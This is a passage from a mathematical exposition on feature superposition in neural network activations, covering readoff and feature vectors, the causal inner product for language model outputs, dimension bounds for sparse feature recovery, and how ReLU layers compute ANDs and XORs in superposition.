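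For any matrix M, the average squared length of Mx over unit vectors x that cover all directions evenly is the sum of the squared entries of M, divided by d. This average, s², is the same for the u's and the w's. The u's and w's are independent, so the cross terms average to almost zero, and the transformed feature vectors M(3u + w) have an average squared length of 9s² + s² = 10s². Two feature vectors from the same bundle share only u, so their average dot product after the transformation is 9s². The ratio of this dot product to the average squared length is 0.9 whatever M is. If some M gave all the feature vectors a length near 1 and dot products below 0.1, the ratio would be about 0.1 or less, so no M can do this.

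So features can be readable without being almost orthogonal in any basis, at least if "almost orthogonal" includes having roughly equal lengths. Hänni and colleagues were confident that this would remain true without the condition on length, but they had not proved it. In their version w is much shorter than u, so two vectors in a bundle are almost parallel. They also observed that it remains true if the length of the readoff vectors is limited to some large constant, because a w one hundredth as long as u still gives a counterexample.

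With bundles, the interference from one active feature has variance 10/d instead of 1/d, so a layer needs about ten times as many dimensions for the same typical error. With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical error would be 0.35 instead of 0.11. Training that pushes a network to save space would therefore also push it somewhat away from bundles, if it can do without them. The example doesn't show whether any trained network uses them.

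### Linear relations between feature vectors

Some arrangements of feature vectors do make reading impossible. In superposition the feature vectors must satisfy linear relations, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions do. Suppose that one of them is a combination of others:

φ_i = α_1φ_1 + α_2φ_2 + …

Take the dot product of both sides with r_i. If RΦ is within ε of the identity matrix, the left side is at least 1 − ε and each r_i · φ_j on the right has size at most ε. Therefore

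|α_1| + |α_2| + … ≥ (1 − ε)/ε.

If φ_3 = φ_1 + φ_2, the coefficients sum to 2, so ε must be at least 1/3. This bound holds even if only one feature is ever active at a time, although a nonlinear decoder could then tell the three features apart.

A linear relation that spreads over many vectors is harmless. The set of 2,048 vectors in 1,024 dimensions from the previous section consists of the axes and the scaled rows of a Hadamard matrix. Each axis is a combination of all 1,024 Hadamard vectors, with coefficients of 1/32 or −1/32 whose absolute values add up to 32. Reading each feature with its own vector gives a signal of exactly 1 and interference of 1/32 per active feature, so by the same argument the total could not be smaller than 32. The relation can cause confusion only when many of these features are active at once, and sparsity rules out such inputs.

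The argument assumes that RΦ is close to the identity, and accurate readings alone don't ensure that. They do if every feature also has a *minimal pair*, meaning two inputs x and x′ between which feature i changes from 0 to 1 and no other feature changes. The activation vector then changes by exactly φ_i. For any readoff vector r_j, both readings are correct to within ε, so their difference r_j · φ_i is within 2ε of 1 if j = i and within 2ε of 0 otherwise. The earlier derivation needed inputs on which only one feature is active. Minimal pairs are more likely to occur in real text, because any number of other features can be active as long as they don't change.

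When features depend on one another there may be no minimal pairs, and relations that would otherwise be fatal become harmless. Hänni and colleagues give the example of two 0/1 features together with their AND (both are active) and their OR (at least one is active). On every input,

f_1 + f_2 = f_AND + f_OR.

Let the activation vector be (f_1, f_2, f_AND), where f_1 and f_2 are binary features and f_AND is their AND. The readoff vector (1, 1, −1) gives OR exactly, so four features can be read perfectly from three dimensions. The four readoff vectors satisfy a relation with small coefficients, r_OR = r_1 + r_2 − r_AND, but the features can still be read exactly because they satisfy the same relation. Feature 1 has no minimal pair, because switching it on also switches on OR if feature 2 is off, and AND if feature 2 is on.

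In this case the activations don't determine the feature vectors, because we can add any vector v to φ_1 and φ_2 and subtract it from φ_AND and φ_OR without changing any activation vector. The simplest choice gives OR a feature vector of zero, even though OR can be read off perfectly. Taking v = (1, 1, 0) changes OR's feature vector to (−1, −1, 0), whose dot product with OR's readoff vector is −2. So a feature can have a good readoff vector without having a unique feature vector.

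Mutually exclusive features behave in a similar way. Suppose every text is in exactly one of three languages, whose feature vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. These vectors add up to zero, so accurate readings would be impossible if the languages could occur independently. But with exactly one language active, ⅔(φ_i · a(x)) + ⅓ is 1 for the right language and 0 for the others. The added constant is necessary because no dot product alone can give these values.

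### One geometry for both kinds of vector

Both kinds of vector can be studied at the output of a language model. The model predicts each word y in its vocabulary as the next word with probability proportional to exp(a(x) · γ(y)), where a(x) is the model's last activation vector and γ(y) is the output vector for y. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the change-of-basis argument applies here. If every output vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix and every activation vector by the matrix's inverse transpose, all the predictions stay the same. Training depends only on the predictions, so there is no obvious reason for ordinary cosines between these vectors to be meaningful.

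A concept W, such as male/female, then has two vectors, a readoff vector r_W and a feature vector φ_W. r_W is the difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king", which should point the same way as the difference between those of "woman" and "man". It acts as a readoff vector because its dot product with a(x) is the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king". φ_W is the change in a(x) when "He is the monarch of England" becomes "She is the monarch of England".

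Park and colleagues call two concepts *causally separable* if they can vary freely. Male/female and English/French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English/French and English/Russian are not. Park and colleagues prove that φ_W · r_W is positive, and that φ_W · r_Z is zero for any concept Z that is separable from W. Apart from scale, this is the condition that RΦ equals the identity.

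They then look for an inner product under which the two vectors match. A *causal inner product* replaces the dot product of r_W and r_Z with r_Wᵀ Q r_Z, where the matrix Q is chosen to make this product zero whenever W and Z are separable. Suppose d − 1 concepts are separable from W, and their readoff vectors together with r_W form a basis of the space. Then Q r_W must point along φ_W, because both have a positive dot product with r_W and zero dot product with the other readoff vectors, and only one direction meets those conditions. Q therefore converts readoff vectors into feature vectors. This doesn't contradict Yao and colleagues, because Q changes with the basis. If we use Q to choose new coordinates, each concept's two vectors coincide and separable concepts are orthogonal.

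For any d concepts with linearly independent readoff vectors, some Q makes those vectors orthogonal. A way to find Q without knowing the concepts beforehand would be informative. Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows Q to a family with d free numbers. They have no principle for choosing within this family, so they take the simplest member, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Using this Q amounts to *whitening*, a change of coordinates after which the output vectors vary equally in all directions.

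They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has 4,096 dimensions, using 27 concepts defined by between 4 and 63 word pairs each. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences within pairs lined up with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did. Most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. The French/Spanish readoff vector also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the male/female vector did not.

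Park and colleagues also added multiples of Q r_W to the activation vector. After "Long live the", a push in the male/female direction made "queen" the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" hardly moved. By algebra, the change in those odds is the causal inner product of r_W with the difference between the output vectors of "King" and "king". The experiment therefore measures orthogonality again, on particular word pairs, and is not independent evidence for Q. The Wikipedia test does use independent data, but it supports the readoff vector and makes no real use of Q. A more informative test would compare Q r_W with measured differences between contexts such as the "he" and "she" sentences. Park and colleagues used Q in place of such differences because suitable pairs of prompts are hard to find.

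The case for this particular Q therefore rests mostly on the orthogonality. In *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal, whether or not the concepts are separable. They also claim that the definition admits an inner product that is zero for every pair of different vectors. This second claim is false, because no inner product makes a nonzero vector orthogonal to twice itself. The whitening objection is stronger, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016, so we'd expect unrelated directions to be nearly orthogonal anyway.

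Chance is a less plausible explanation for the concepts that are not orthogonal, but part of that pattern also follows automatically from the choice of word pairs. The pairs "accept"/"accepts" and "accept"/"accepted" share their first word. Even if the vectors for all three words are orthogonal and equally long, the two difference vectors have a cosine of 1/2.

In LLaMA-2, separable concepts were already mostly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, which surprised Park and colleagues, though whitening removed some large overlaps that involved word frequency. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the causal inner product reflected the meanings of the concepts, while the ordinary dot product did not. So the choice of inner product can matter a lot in practice, even if near-orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence that a particular choice is right. Yao and colleagues treat the dispute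 as one about which inner product justifies calling concepts orthogonal.

Other limits come from the definition of a concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the method needs two-valued concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. Truthfulness has no such pairs, and one pair of words can fit several concepts at once. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the approach does not extend naturally to features like the Golden Gate Bridge, which have no opposite. Superposition is a further obstacle because at most d nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, whatever the inner product, so more than d mutually separable concepts can't all be exactly orthogonal.

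Some later work builds on the shared geometry. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to put word vectors and context vectors into one space. The three researchers who introduced the causal inner product have since moved away from a single fixed geometry. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between two activation vectors by how much the model's predictions differ. They call adding a readoff vector directly to an activation vector a "type mismatch", and propose adding it instead to the average output vector that the model's predictions imply. For a small step, this is the same as adding the inverse covariance matrix times r_W to the activation vector, much as in 2023. But the covariance now weights each word by its current probability, so both the covariance and the conversion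 between readoff vectors and feature vectors change with the context.

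## How many dimensions each sense requires

The linear-combination sense by itself puts no limit on the number of features. We could assign each of a million features a vector in the plane and let each activation vector be the sum of the active features' vectors. But very different sets of features would produce almost the same activation vector, and no later layer could distinguish them. A useful count has to specify a decoder, an accuracy and a set of inputs. Shi and colleagues observe that bounds which seem to conflict often differ in the decoder, the distribution of feature values or the permitted error.

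The running example in this section has a million features, of which at most 20 are active on any input.

### Recovery by any method

Suppose the activation vector is a sum, a(x) = Φf(x), and we may use any procedure to recover the feature values from it. Recovering them is a problem in *compressed sensing*, the study of how to reconstruct a long list of numbers from a few linear measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Here the list is the m feature values, and the measurements are the d entries of the activation vector.

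When m is larger than d, infinitely many lists of feature values fit the same activation vector, so identifying the right one relies on sparsity. Searching directly for the list with the fewest nonzero entries would mean trying an enormous number of combinations. *ℓ1 minimisation* instead finds the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce the activation vector exactly. Computers can do this efficiently, and the solution tends to contain many exact zeros.

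The three vectors that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle give a small example. They add up to zero, so adding the same number t to all three feature values leaves the activation vector unchanged. If feature 1 is active alone, the candidates are (1 + t, t, t). Their absolute values have the smallest sum at t = 0, which is the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and the smallest sum is at t = −1. The method then returns (0, 0, −1), which is wrong, because two active features out of three are too many for two dimensions. (If we knew that feature values are never negative, t could not go below 0 and the answer would be right again.)

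The same example shows that ℓ1 minimisation is not a linear operation. It decodes feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone correctly, but when we add the two activation vectors, its output is not the sum of the two earlier outputs.

Garg and colleagues quote the classical theorem that, for some Φ with d of order k log(m/k), ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse list exactly. In the running example, k ln(m/k) is about 216, so the theorem's d is about 216 times an unspecified constant.

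Vompa quotes a condition on Φ that is enough for this. The squared length of any combination of at most 2k feature vectors must be within about 41% of the sum of its squared coefficients, which it would equal if the vectors were exactly orthogonal and of length 1. Two different k-sparse lists differ in at most 2k places, so if they had the same activation vector, their difference would give a combination of length zero, which the condition rules out. Coherence measures the overlap of only two feature vectors at a time, and adding up the worst case for every pair gives a loose bound. This condition applies to whole groups, where overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel.

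With perfect precision and unlimited computing time, even the logarithm would be unnecessary, and 2k dimensions, or 40 in the running example, would be enough. Any 2k random vectors in that space are linearly independent, so no two k-sparse lists share an activation vector. But some lists would have nearly identical activation vectors, so a tiny error in the activations could produce a completely different answer. Stable recovery requires the logarithm, and Vompa cites a matching lower bound for recovery that has to tolerate noise.

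### One dot product per feature, on every input

Now suppose that each feature must also have a readoff vector whose dot product with the activation vector is within ε of the feature's value, on every k-sparse input with values between −1 and 1. This requires both senses at once. Garg and colleagues prove that d of order k² log m is enough and that d must be at least of order

(k² / log k) · log(m/k).

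The upper bound comes from random feature vectors with coherence ε/k, each used as its own readoff vector. With ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance that the random draw fails, this construction needs about 103,000 dimensions in the running example. The lower bound means that no other choice of feature vectors and readoff vectors could do much better as k grows. It holds when ε is larger than k√(5k/m), which is 0.2 in the running example.

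The proof of the lower bound has to use the matrix RΦ. Showing that many feature vectors in a small space must overlap is not enough, because feature vectors that share a large component can overlap heavily and still have good readoffs.

As before, the diagonal entry in row i of this matrix is at least 1 − ε. We call any other entry in the row *large* if its size is more than ε/k. If the row had k large entries of the same sign, an input with exactly those k features active would make the reading for feature i off by more than ε, even though feature i is absent. A row with 2k large entries must contain k of the same sign, so we only need to show that if d is too small, some row has at least 2k large entries.

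By Alon's rank bound, a matrix whose diagonal entries are close to 1, with no large entries off the diagonal, has rank at least order (k²/log k) log m. The rank of RΦ is at most d, so if d is smaller than this, RΦ has at least one large off-diagonal entry. But the readings can still be accurate with a few such entries.

Garg and colleagues therefore apply the bound to every smaller matrix formed by keeping only the rows and columns of m/(4k + 1) features. Each of these matrices also has rank at most d, so if d is below the claimed bound, each must contain a large entry too. In the running example, any group of about 12,350 features includes a pair in which one feature interferes strongly with the reading of the other.

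We can draw each feature as a dot and join every such pair with a line. *Turán's theorem* gives the minimum number of lines needed for every group of a given size to contain at least one. The drawing with the fewest lines divides the dots into equal clusters and joins all the dots within each cluster. The number of clusters is one less than the group size, so any group of that size has two dots in the same cluster. Here each cluster has about 81 dots, so every dot is joined to 80 others, which makes 40 million lines.

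Each line stands for at least one large entry. With 40 million large entries in a million rows, some row has at least 40 (2k) of them. At least 20 of those have the same sign, and an input with just those 20 features active gives a reading wrong by more than ε. So d could not have been that small.

The constant in Alon's bound is unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give a number of dimensions for the running example, but a cruder argument does. The rank of a matrix is at least the square of its diagonal sum divided by the sum of its squared entries. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* uses this fact for readoff vectors that differ from the feature vectors. With ε = 0.5, the squares of the large entries in a row add up to at most 0.5, and the squares of the million small entries add up to at most 625. Scaling the row to make its diagonal entry 1 can multiply these sums by up to four. The squares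 in each row then add up to at most about 2,500, so the rank is at least 1,000,000/2,500, or 400.

That is exactly k², so the crude argument already gives the quadratic growth, and Alon's bound and Turán's theorem add the logarithms. The range from 400 to 103,000 is too wide to determine how large a real layer has to be, but doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions that ℓ1 minimisation needs and roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear readoffs need.

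### Thresholds and ReLUs

A neuron adds a constant to its dot product and applies a nonlinearity, and it may only need to detect whether a feature is present. Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound holds for detection. Suppose the features are 0 or 1, and each has a threshold t_i such that, on every input with at most k active features, its reading is above t_i exactly when the feature is active. If k is below √m, the number of dimensions must still be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

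Only the last step of the proof changes. We scale each readoff vector so that r_i · φ_i = 1. The threshold then lies between 0 and 1, because the reading is 0 when nothing is active and 1 when only feature i is active. If d is too small, some row i has 2k entries larger than about 1/k in absolute value. If k of them are positive, activating those features gives a reading above 1 although feature i is absent. If k of them are negative, activating k − 1 of them together with feature i gives a reading below 0 although feature i is present. Garg and colleagues write out only the positive case, but the negative case also works if the entries are larger than 1/(k − 1) in absolute value.

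The theorem also covers neurons that add a constant and apply a ReLU, because whenever such a neuron classifies every input correctly, a threshold applied directly to the dot product does too. The earlier ReLU readings of two features in one dimension are consistent with the theorem because they fail when both features are active.

### A loss that ignores absent features

These bounds apply when several features are active together. If only one feature is active at a time, two dimensions are enough for any number of features under the threshold test. For example, 100 unit vectors can be spaced evenly around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart. Reading a feature with its own vector gives 1 when that feature is active and at most about 0.998 when another one is, so a threshold between those values always correctly separates the two cases.

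One objection is that the apparent need for more dimensions or a nonlinearity comes partly from the choice of loss. Toy models of superposition normally penalise errors on all features, including absent ones. If the training loss counts only the error on an active target feature, even a purely linear network can represent dozens of features in two dimensions, and other, weaker features can be active at the same time.

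This loss leaves out the hard part, which is keeping the readings of absent features near 0. On the circle, the active feature's reading is 1, so the loss is zero. But 32 of the 99 absent features have readings above 1/2, and the squared errors of the absent features add up to 49. Giving every feature a reading of 0 would produce a total squared error of only 1. Scaling down the circle's readings by the best factor gives 0.98, which is barely better.

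A neuron in the next layer receives no information about which feature is active beyond its own dot product, so a false positive affects it in the same way as a real feature. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, has discussed the need to read features with little interference under the name "linear readability".

The alternative loss does make sense if a later step compares all the readings and keeps only the largest. The largest reading is always the right one when one feature on the circle is active, but often isn't when two are. For example, if two features 36 degrees apart are active, their sum points halfway between them. The feature in that direction is absent but reads 1.90, while the two active features each read 1.81. So comparing the readings removes the false positives only when the other active features are weak or missing.

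### Linear readoffs without the sum

The quadratic lower bound assumes that the activation vector is the sum of the feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's true value. Garg and colleagues leave open what happens to linear readoffs without this assumption.

Vompa tried changing the multipliers to make up for interference. If interference would lower the reading of an active feature from 1 to 0, writing the feature with a multiplier of 2 brings the reading back to 1. The larger multiplier also changes the other readings, so an optimiser has to adjust all the multipliers for an input together. The aim is for every active feature to read higher than every absent one. With these multipliers, the same one-step readoff identified the active features better than with the plain sum.

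In principle, the saving in dimensions is large. Suppose the readoff vectors, which are the rows of R, are random and fixed, and that we can choose the best activation vector for each input separately. By linear programming duality, the smallest achievable error equals the largest value of f · y over all lists y that satisfy Rᵀy = 0 and whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For random R, such a list can't be concentrated on a few entries, and its Euclidean length is at most of order √(log(m/d)/d). ℓ1 minimisation works for the same reason. Since f has Euclidean length at most √k, the error is at most of order √(k log(m/d)/d). For a fixed ε, d of order k log m is therefore enough for every k-sparse input.

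So neither sense alone requires a quadratic number of dimensions. The k² arises when the network must both write its features as a plain sum and read each one with a single dot product. The argument shows only that suitable activation vectors exist. A network would still have to compute them, which could mean solving an optimisation problem for every input.

### Worst-case and typical inputs

Under the plain sum, the lower bound depends on an input whose active features all push one reading in the same direction. Vompa instead fixes a set of active features, draws the feature vectors at random and asks how likely it is that all m readings are within ε. Without noise, the probability is at least 1 − δ if

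d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This result is linear in k and turns the earlier estimate for typical inputs into a theorem. Vompa notes that Thomas and colleagues (2021) had already found the same scaling in *hyperdimensional computing*, which represents symbols by long random vectors and sets of symbols by sums of those vectors. Their analysis treats the feature values as part of the vectors, while Vompa's allows any values between −1 and 1 that do not depend on the vectors.

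The table compares the requirements for the running example, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 for the linear readoffs.

| Inputs covered | Decoder | Sufficient number of dimensions | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every k-sparse input | ℓ1 minimisation | order k ln(m/k) | 216 times a constant |
| One set of active features, fixed in advance | Dot products with the feature vectors | (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) | about 3,060 |
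| Every k-sparse input | Dot products with the feature vectors | (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) | about 103,000 |

The two linear results are consistent, and we can get from one to the other by counting inputs. To cover every input, the failure probabilities of all possible active sets must add up to less than δ. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million. Accounting for all these sets and their possible signs raises the logarithm in Vompa's formula from 19 to about 267 and the number of dimensions to about 43,000. The logarithm of the number of active sets grows roughly in proportion to k, and the formula already contains one factor of k, so the number of dimensions grows roughly as k². It is lower than 103,000 here because this calculation doesn't assume that every pair of vectors has the worst possible overlap.

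Vompa's theorem fixes the active set before drawing the vectors, but a trained network has fixed vectors and then receives many different texts. If the vectors are random and the texts are independent of them, the expected share of misread texts is still at most δ. However, training can arrange the vectors according to which features occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because each makes the other more likely. The interference between them then usually helps, but it could cause a misreading of a text about Christmas in July.

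Ivanitskiy and colleagues keep the vectors fixed and make the active set random, which is closer to how a network is used. They guarantee about d/ln m active features, compared with √(d/ln m) in the worst case for Gaussian vectors, but only if coherence is low. For a million unit vectors and a 1% chance of failure, coherence must be below 0.039, and random vectors typically need around 35,000 dimensions to achieve that. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover a random code at 3,060 dimensions, although Vompa's does.

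Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for the worst case, which a computer can run on any set of feature vectors. For each feature, the test takes the dot products of its vector with all the others, then adds the k largest positive ones to the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative ones. Thresholds work for every set of up to k active features exactly when, for every feature, this total is less than the squared length of its vector. The positive terms add up to the highest reading the feature can have when it is absent, and the negative terms add up to the most its reading can fall when it is present.

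A structured set of vectors can pass this test in far fewer dimensions than the random construction needs for its guarantee. The 2,048 vectors built earlier from the axes and a Hadamard matrix have dot products of at most 1/32 in absolute value, so they pass for k up to 16 in only 1,024 dimensions. The random construction would need more than 30,000 dimensions to guarantee readings within 0.5 in that case, far more than the 2,048 needed to give each feature its own dimension.

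Another example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows how cautious worst-case limits can be. In an equiangular tight frame of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, any two vectors have a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7. With four active features, an absent feature can read as high as 4/7, and a present one can read as low as 1 − 3/7 = 4/7. No threshold separates these readings, so the worst-case limit is three active features. But they also show an input with six active features on which a single threshold identifies exactly those six.

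Vompa tested the typical-case theory in simulations that used random vectors in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 512 to 4,096 features and 2 to 24 active at once. Each combination had 40,000 noiseless trials, with every active feature set to 1. Vompa compared the share of trials in which at least one reading fell outside its tolerance with an estimate that treats interference as normally distributed. The measured share and the estimate grew closer as failures became rarer, down to a failure rate of 0.25%. Below that rate, there were too few failures to count reliably.

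The normal estimate is slightly less conservative than the theorem and gives about 2,630 dimensions for the running example instead of 3,060. Allowing for noise can make a larger difference. If we reserve half of the permitted error for noise, the theorem's requirement quadruples to about 12,200.

The simulations, like the theorem, choose vectors and active features independently, so they test the calculation but not whether language models satisfy its assumptions. Vompa says it remains unknown how far language models use such representations. Some evidence suggests that learned vectors differ from random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* examined 40 released decoder matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find feature vectors in a model's activations. For each matrix, it calculated a number of active features that guarantees at least one feature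 cannot be recovered by any dot product and constant. For all 40, this number was 4 to 40 lower than for a random matrix of the same shape. This too is a worst-case result, and it does not show that readings fail more often on ordinary text.

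## When a layer has computed a new feature

So far we have discussed how to read out features that a layer already represents. Networks also compute new features from old ones. For example, if a layer represents "the text is in French" and "the text is about a dog", a later computation may need "the text is in French and about a dog". What does it mean for a layer to have computed this new feature?

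A dot product can detect some features that a layer has not computed. Suppose features A and B have exact readoff vectors r_A and r_B. The dot product of r_A + r_B with the activation vector is f_A + f_B, which equals 2 when both features are present and 0 or 1 otherwise. A threshold at 1.5 therefore detects "A and B" perfectly, although the layer has only stored A and B. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, remarks in passing that models represent ANDs automatically, which is right in the weak sense that a dot product with a threshold can detect them.

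The ε grade is stricter. The best linear reading of the AND from A and B alone is (f_A + f_B)/2 − 1/4, which takes the values −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 and is always off by exactly 1/4. No linear reading can do better, because the values of any linear reading with a constant have the same total for "neither" and "both" as for "A only" and "B only". For the true AND, the first total is 1 and the second is 0. The errors on the four inputs must account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. If a layer gives the AND to within less than 1/4, a nonlinear step must have computed it.

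### What the next layer can use

Hänni and colleagues defend the ε grade by asking what the next layer of ReLU neurons can compute from its inputs. In their example, the activation vectors fill a square, with x_1 and x_2 each between −1 and 1. Feature 1 is present when x_1 is above 0, and feature 2 when x_2 is above 0, so both are weakly readable. They state that no ReLU layer, however wide, can make the AND of the two features even weakly readable.

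This is false as stated. Three neurons can compute ReLU(x_1), ReLU(−x_1) and ReLU(x_1 − x_2). The first output minus the other two equals the smaller of x_1 and x_2, which is positive exactly when both features are present.

Their proof does establish the weaker claim that the AND never reaches the ε grade for any ε below 1/2, which is enough for their purpose. A layer with fixed weights can change its output by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The points (0.5, δ) and (0.5, −δ) can be arbitrarily close, yet the AND is 1 at the first and 0 at the second, so no layer can give readings near 1 and near 0 for all such pairs. Real data would leave some gap between the two cases, but with a gap of 0.001, the layer would have to magnify differences, including noise, roughly a thousandfold.

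Features that are already ε-readable are much easier to build on. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with two neurons makes their AND and their OR readable with some error ε′, which the theorem doesn't limit, and leave a version with no loss of accuracy as an exercise. Two neurons turn out to be enough for the AND. Let s be the reading of A plus the reading of B, each correct to within 0.1, so that s is within 0.2 of 0, 1 or 2. Then

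[ReLU(s − 1.2) − ReLU(s − 1.8)] / 0.6

is exactly 0 when s is at most 1.2 and exactly 1 when s is at least 1.8. The error in the inputs has disappeared. The same trick works whenever ε is below 1/4, with thresholds at 1 + 2ε and 2 − 2ε.

### Every AND at once

A single neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(f_i + f_j − 1). With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues call the task of computing the AND of every pair the *universal AND*, and show that far fewer neurons are enough when few features are active. This is an example of *computation in superposition*, in which a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons and relies on sparsity to keep them distinguishable. Elhage and colleagues had already given a small example with absolute values.

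Assume for now that each input feature has its own coordinate. The weight from each feature to each neuron is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and each neuron has a bias of −1 before its ReLU. A neuron with N active inputs therefore outputs N − 1, or 0 if N is 0. This output is positive only when at least two inputs are active, but it doesn't show which ones.

To read the AND of features i and j, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. In a layer of d neurons there are about p²d of them. Hänni and colleagues set p = (log m)²/√d, which makes this number about (log m)⁴, so a pair is very unlikely to end up with no neurons. With k features active in total, the reading depends on whether i and j are among them:

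- If both are active, each neuron in the average outputs 1 plus the number of its other active inputs. The reading is about 1 + (k − 2)p.
- If only one is active, each neuron outputs the number of its other active inputs. The reading is about (k − 1)p instead of 0.
- If neither is active, a neuron needs at least two other active inputs to produce any output. The reading is about k(k − 1)p²/2, which is much smaller.

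The errors are never negative, and they all shrink as p shrinks. Since p falls as the layer gets wider, a width that grows only as a power of log m keeps every error within ε when k is fixed.

We can check an example with 8 features and 14 neurons by hand if we replace the random connections with regular ones. Each feature corresponds to a corner of a cube, and each neuron connects to four corners. Six neurons connect to the corners of the six faces, six to the corners of the six rectangles that cut diagonally through the cube, and two to the corners of the two tetrahedra formed by alternate corners. Any two corners share exactly three neurons, and any three share exactly one. The table shows the reading for one pair.

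| Active features | Outputs of the pair's three neurons | Reading | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| both of the pair | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one of the pair, one other | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| two others | 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 or 0 | 0 |
| both of the pair, one other | 2, 1, 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| one of the pair, two others | 2, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| three others | 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 or 0 | 0 |

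So 14 neurons compute 28 ANDs, and a threshold between 2/3 and 1 gives the right answer whenever at most three features are active. It can fail with four, because one feature of the pair plus three others can give a reading of 1 even though the AND is false. If at most two features are active, subtracting 1/6 from every reading brings them all within 1/6 of the truth, which is slightly better than the error of 1/4 available without computing anything. Larger designs are more accurate. One called an inversive plane connects 82 features to 738 neurons so that any two features share ten neurons and any three share one. It computes 3,321 ANDs, and with two active features no reading is off by more than 1/10.

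### Both senses in the output

The output of this layer is close to the sum of the feature vectors φ_ij over all active pairs, where φ_ij has a 1 for every neuron connected to both features and a 0 for every other neuron. A neuron with two active inputs is connected to one active pair, so its entry in the sum is 1, which is also its output. The entry and the output differ only when a neuron has three or more active inputs. For example, three active inputs form three pairs, so the entry is 3, but the neuron outputs 2. Such neurons are rare when p is small, so the linear-combination sense holds approximately.

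The new feature vectors are also almost orthogonal. The cosine between the feature vectors of two pairs is about p if the pairs share a feature and about p² if they don't. The readoff vector that takes the average is φ_ij divided by the number of 1s in it. This is just the feature vector rescaled, so the linear-readoff sense holds too.

The layer here adds a separate vector for the AND whenever both features are present, whereas in the opening example the AND had a readoff vector with a threshold but added nothing of its own to the activations. The output is less sparse than the input, since 20 active features make 190 active ANDs.

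### Random weights, and XOR

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random, normally distributed weights and no constants makes every AND readable, so nobody has to design the connections. The readoff vector for the AND of features i and j has the same positive value at every neuron where the two features' weights have the same sign, and the corresponding negative value at every neuron where the signs differ.

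If feature j is absent, its weights have no effect on the neurons' outputs. Half of the outputs get a plus sign and half a minus sign, more or less at random, so they cancel. If both features are active, two weights of the same sign push a neuron strongly up or strongly down, while weights of opposite sign partly cancel. The ReLU discards the downward pushes and keeps the upward ones, so neurons whose two weights have the same sign have a higher average output, and this difference is the signal. For a fixed number of active features, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√d.

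The same mechanism bears on a puzzle about XOR ("exactly one of A and B"). XOR is harder than AND for a linear reading. The readings for "A only" and "B only" would both have to exceed those for "neither" and "both", but the two totals are equal, so no threshold on A and B works at all. Once a layer has computed the AND, though,

f_XOR = f_A + f_B − 2f_AND,

and r_A + r_B − 2r_AND reads XOR with an error of at most 4ε. Every other yes-or-no function of A and B is also a combination of A, B, their AND and a constant, so all of them become readable together.

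Marks observed that linear probes, which are readoff vectors fitted to labelled examples, can find the XORs of arbitrary features in language models. This is surprising because N features have about 2ᴺ multi-way XORs, and no model could have dedicated capacity for them all. One explanation Marks considers is that the XORs are readable as an accidental by-product of something else and take up no extra capacity. Random weights could produce them this way, but this hasn't been confirmed, since the theorem is about sparse 0/1 features in an untrained layer.

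Whatever the cause, Hänni and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on a concept that no later computation uses. In that case XOR, like OR in the earlier three-dimensional example, has a good readoff vector but no term of its own in the sum.

### Inputs that are already in superposition

The construction above gave each input feature its own coordinate, but a layer inside a language model receives a sum of almost orthogonal vectors. Hänni and colleagues give two different widths for the universal AND in this case. With m features, they give about m^(2/3) neurons in the abstract and about √m in a theorem in the main text, both ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million features, those widths are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons.

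The proof they sketch for the theorem gives m^(2/3). It first reads each feature with its own feature vector, then feeds the readings into the sparse construction. With a few active features, the reading of an absent feature is off by about 1/√d. A neuron connects to about m/√d features, nearly all of them absent, and adds up their errors. The errors have random signs, so the total is about

√(m/√d) · 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4).

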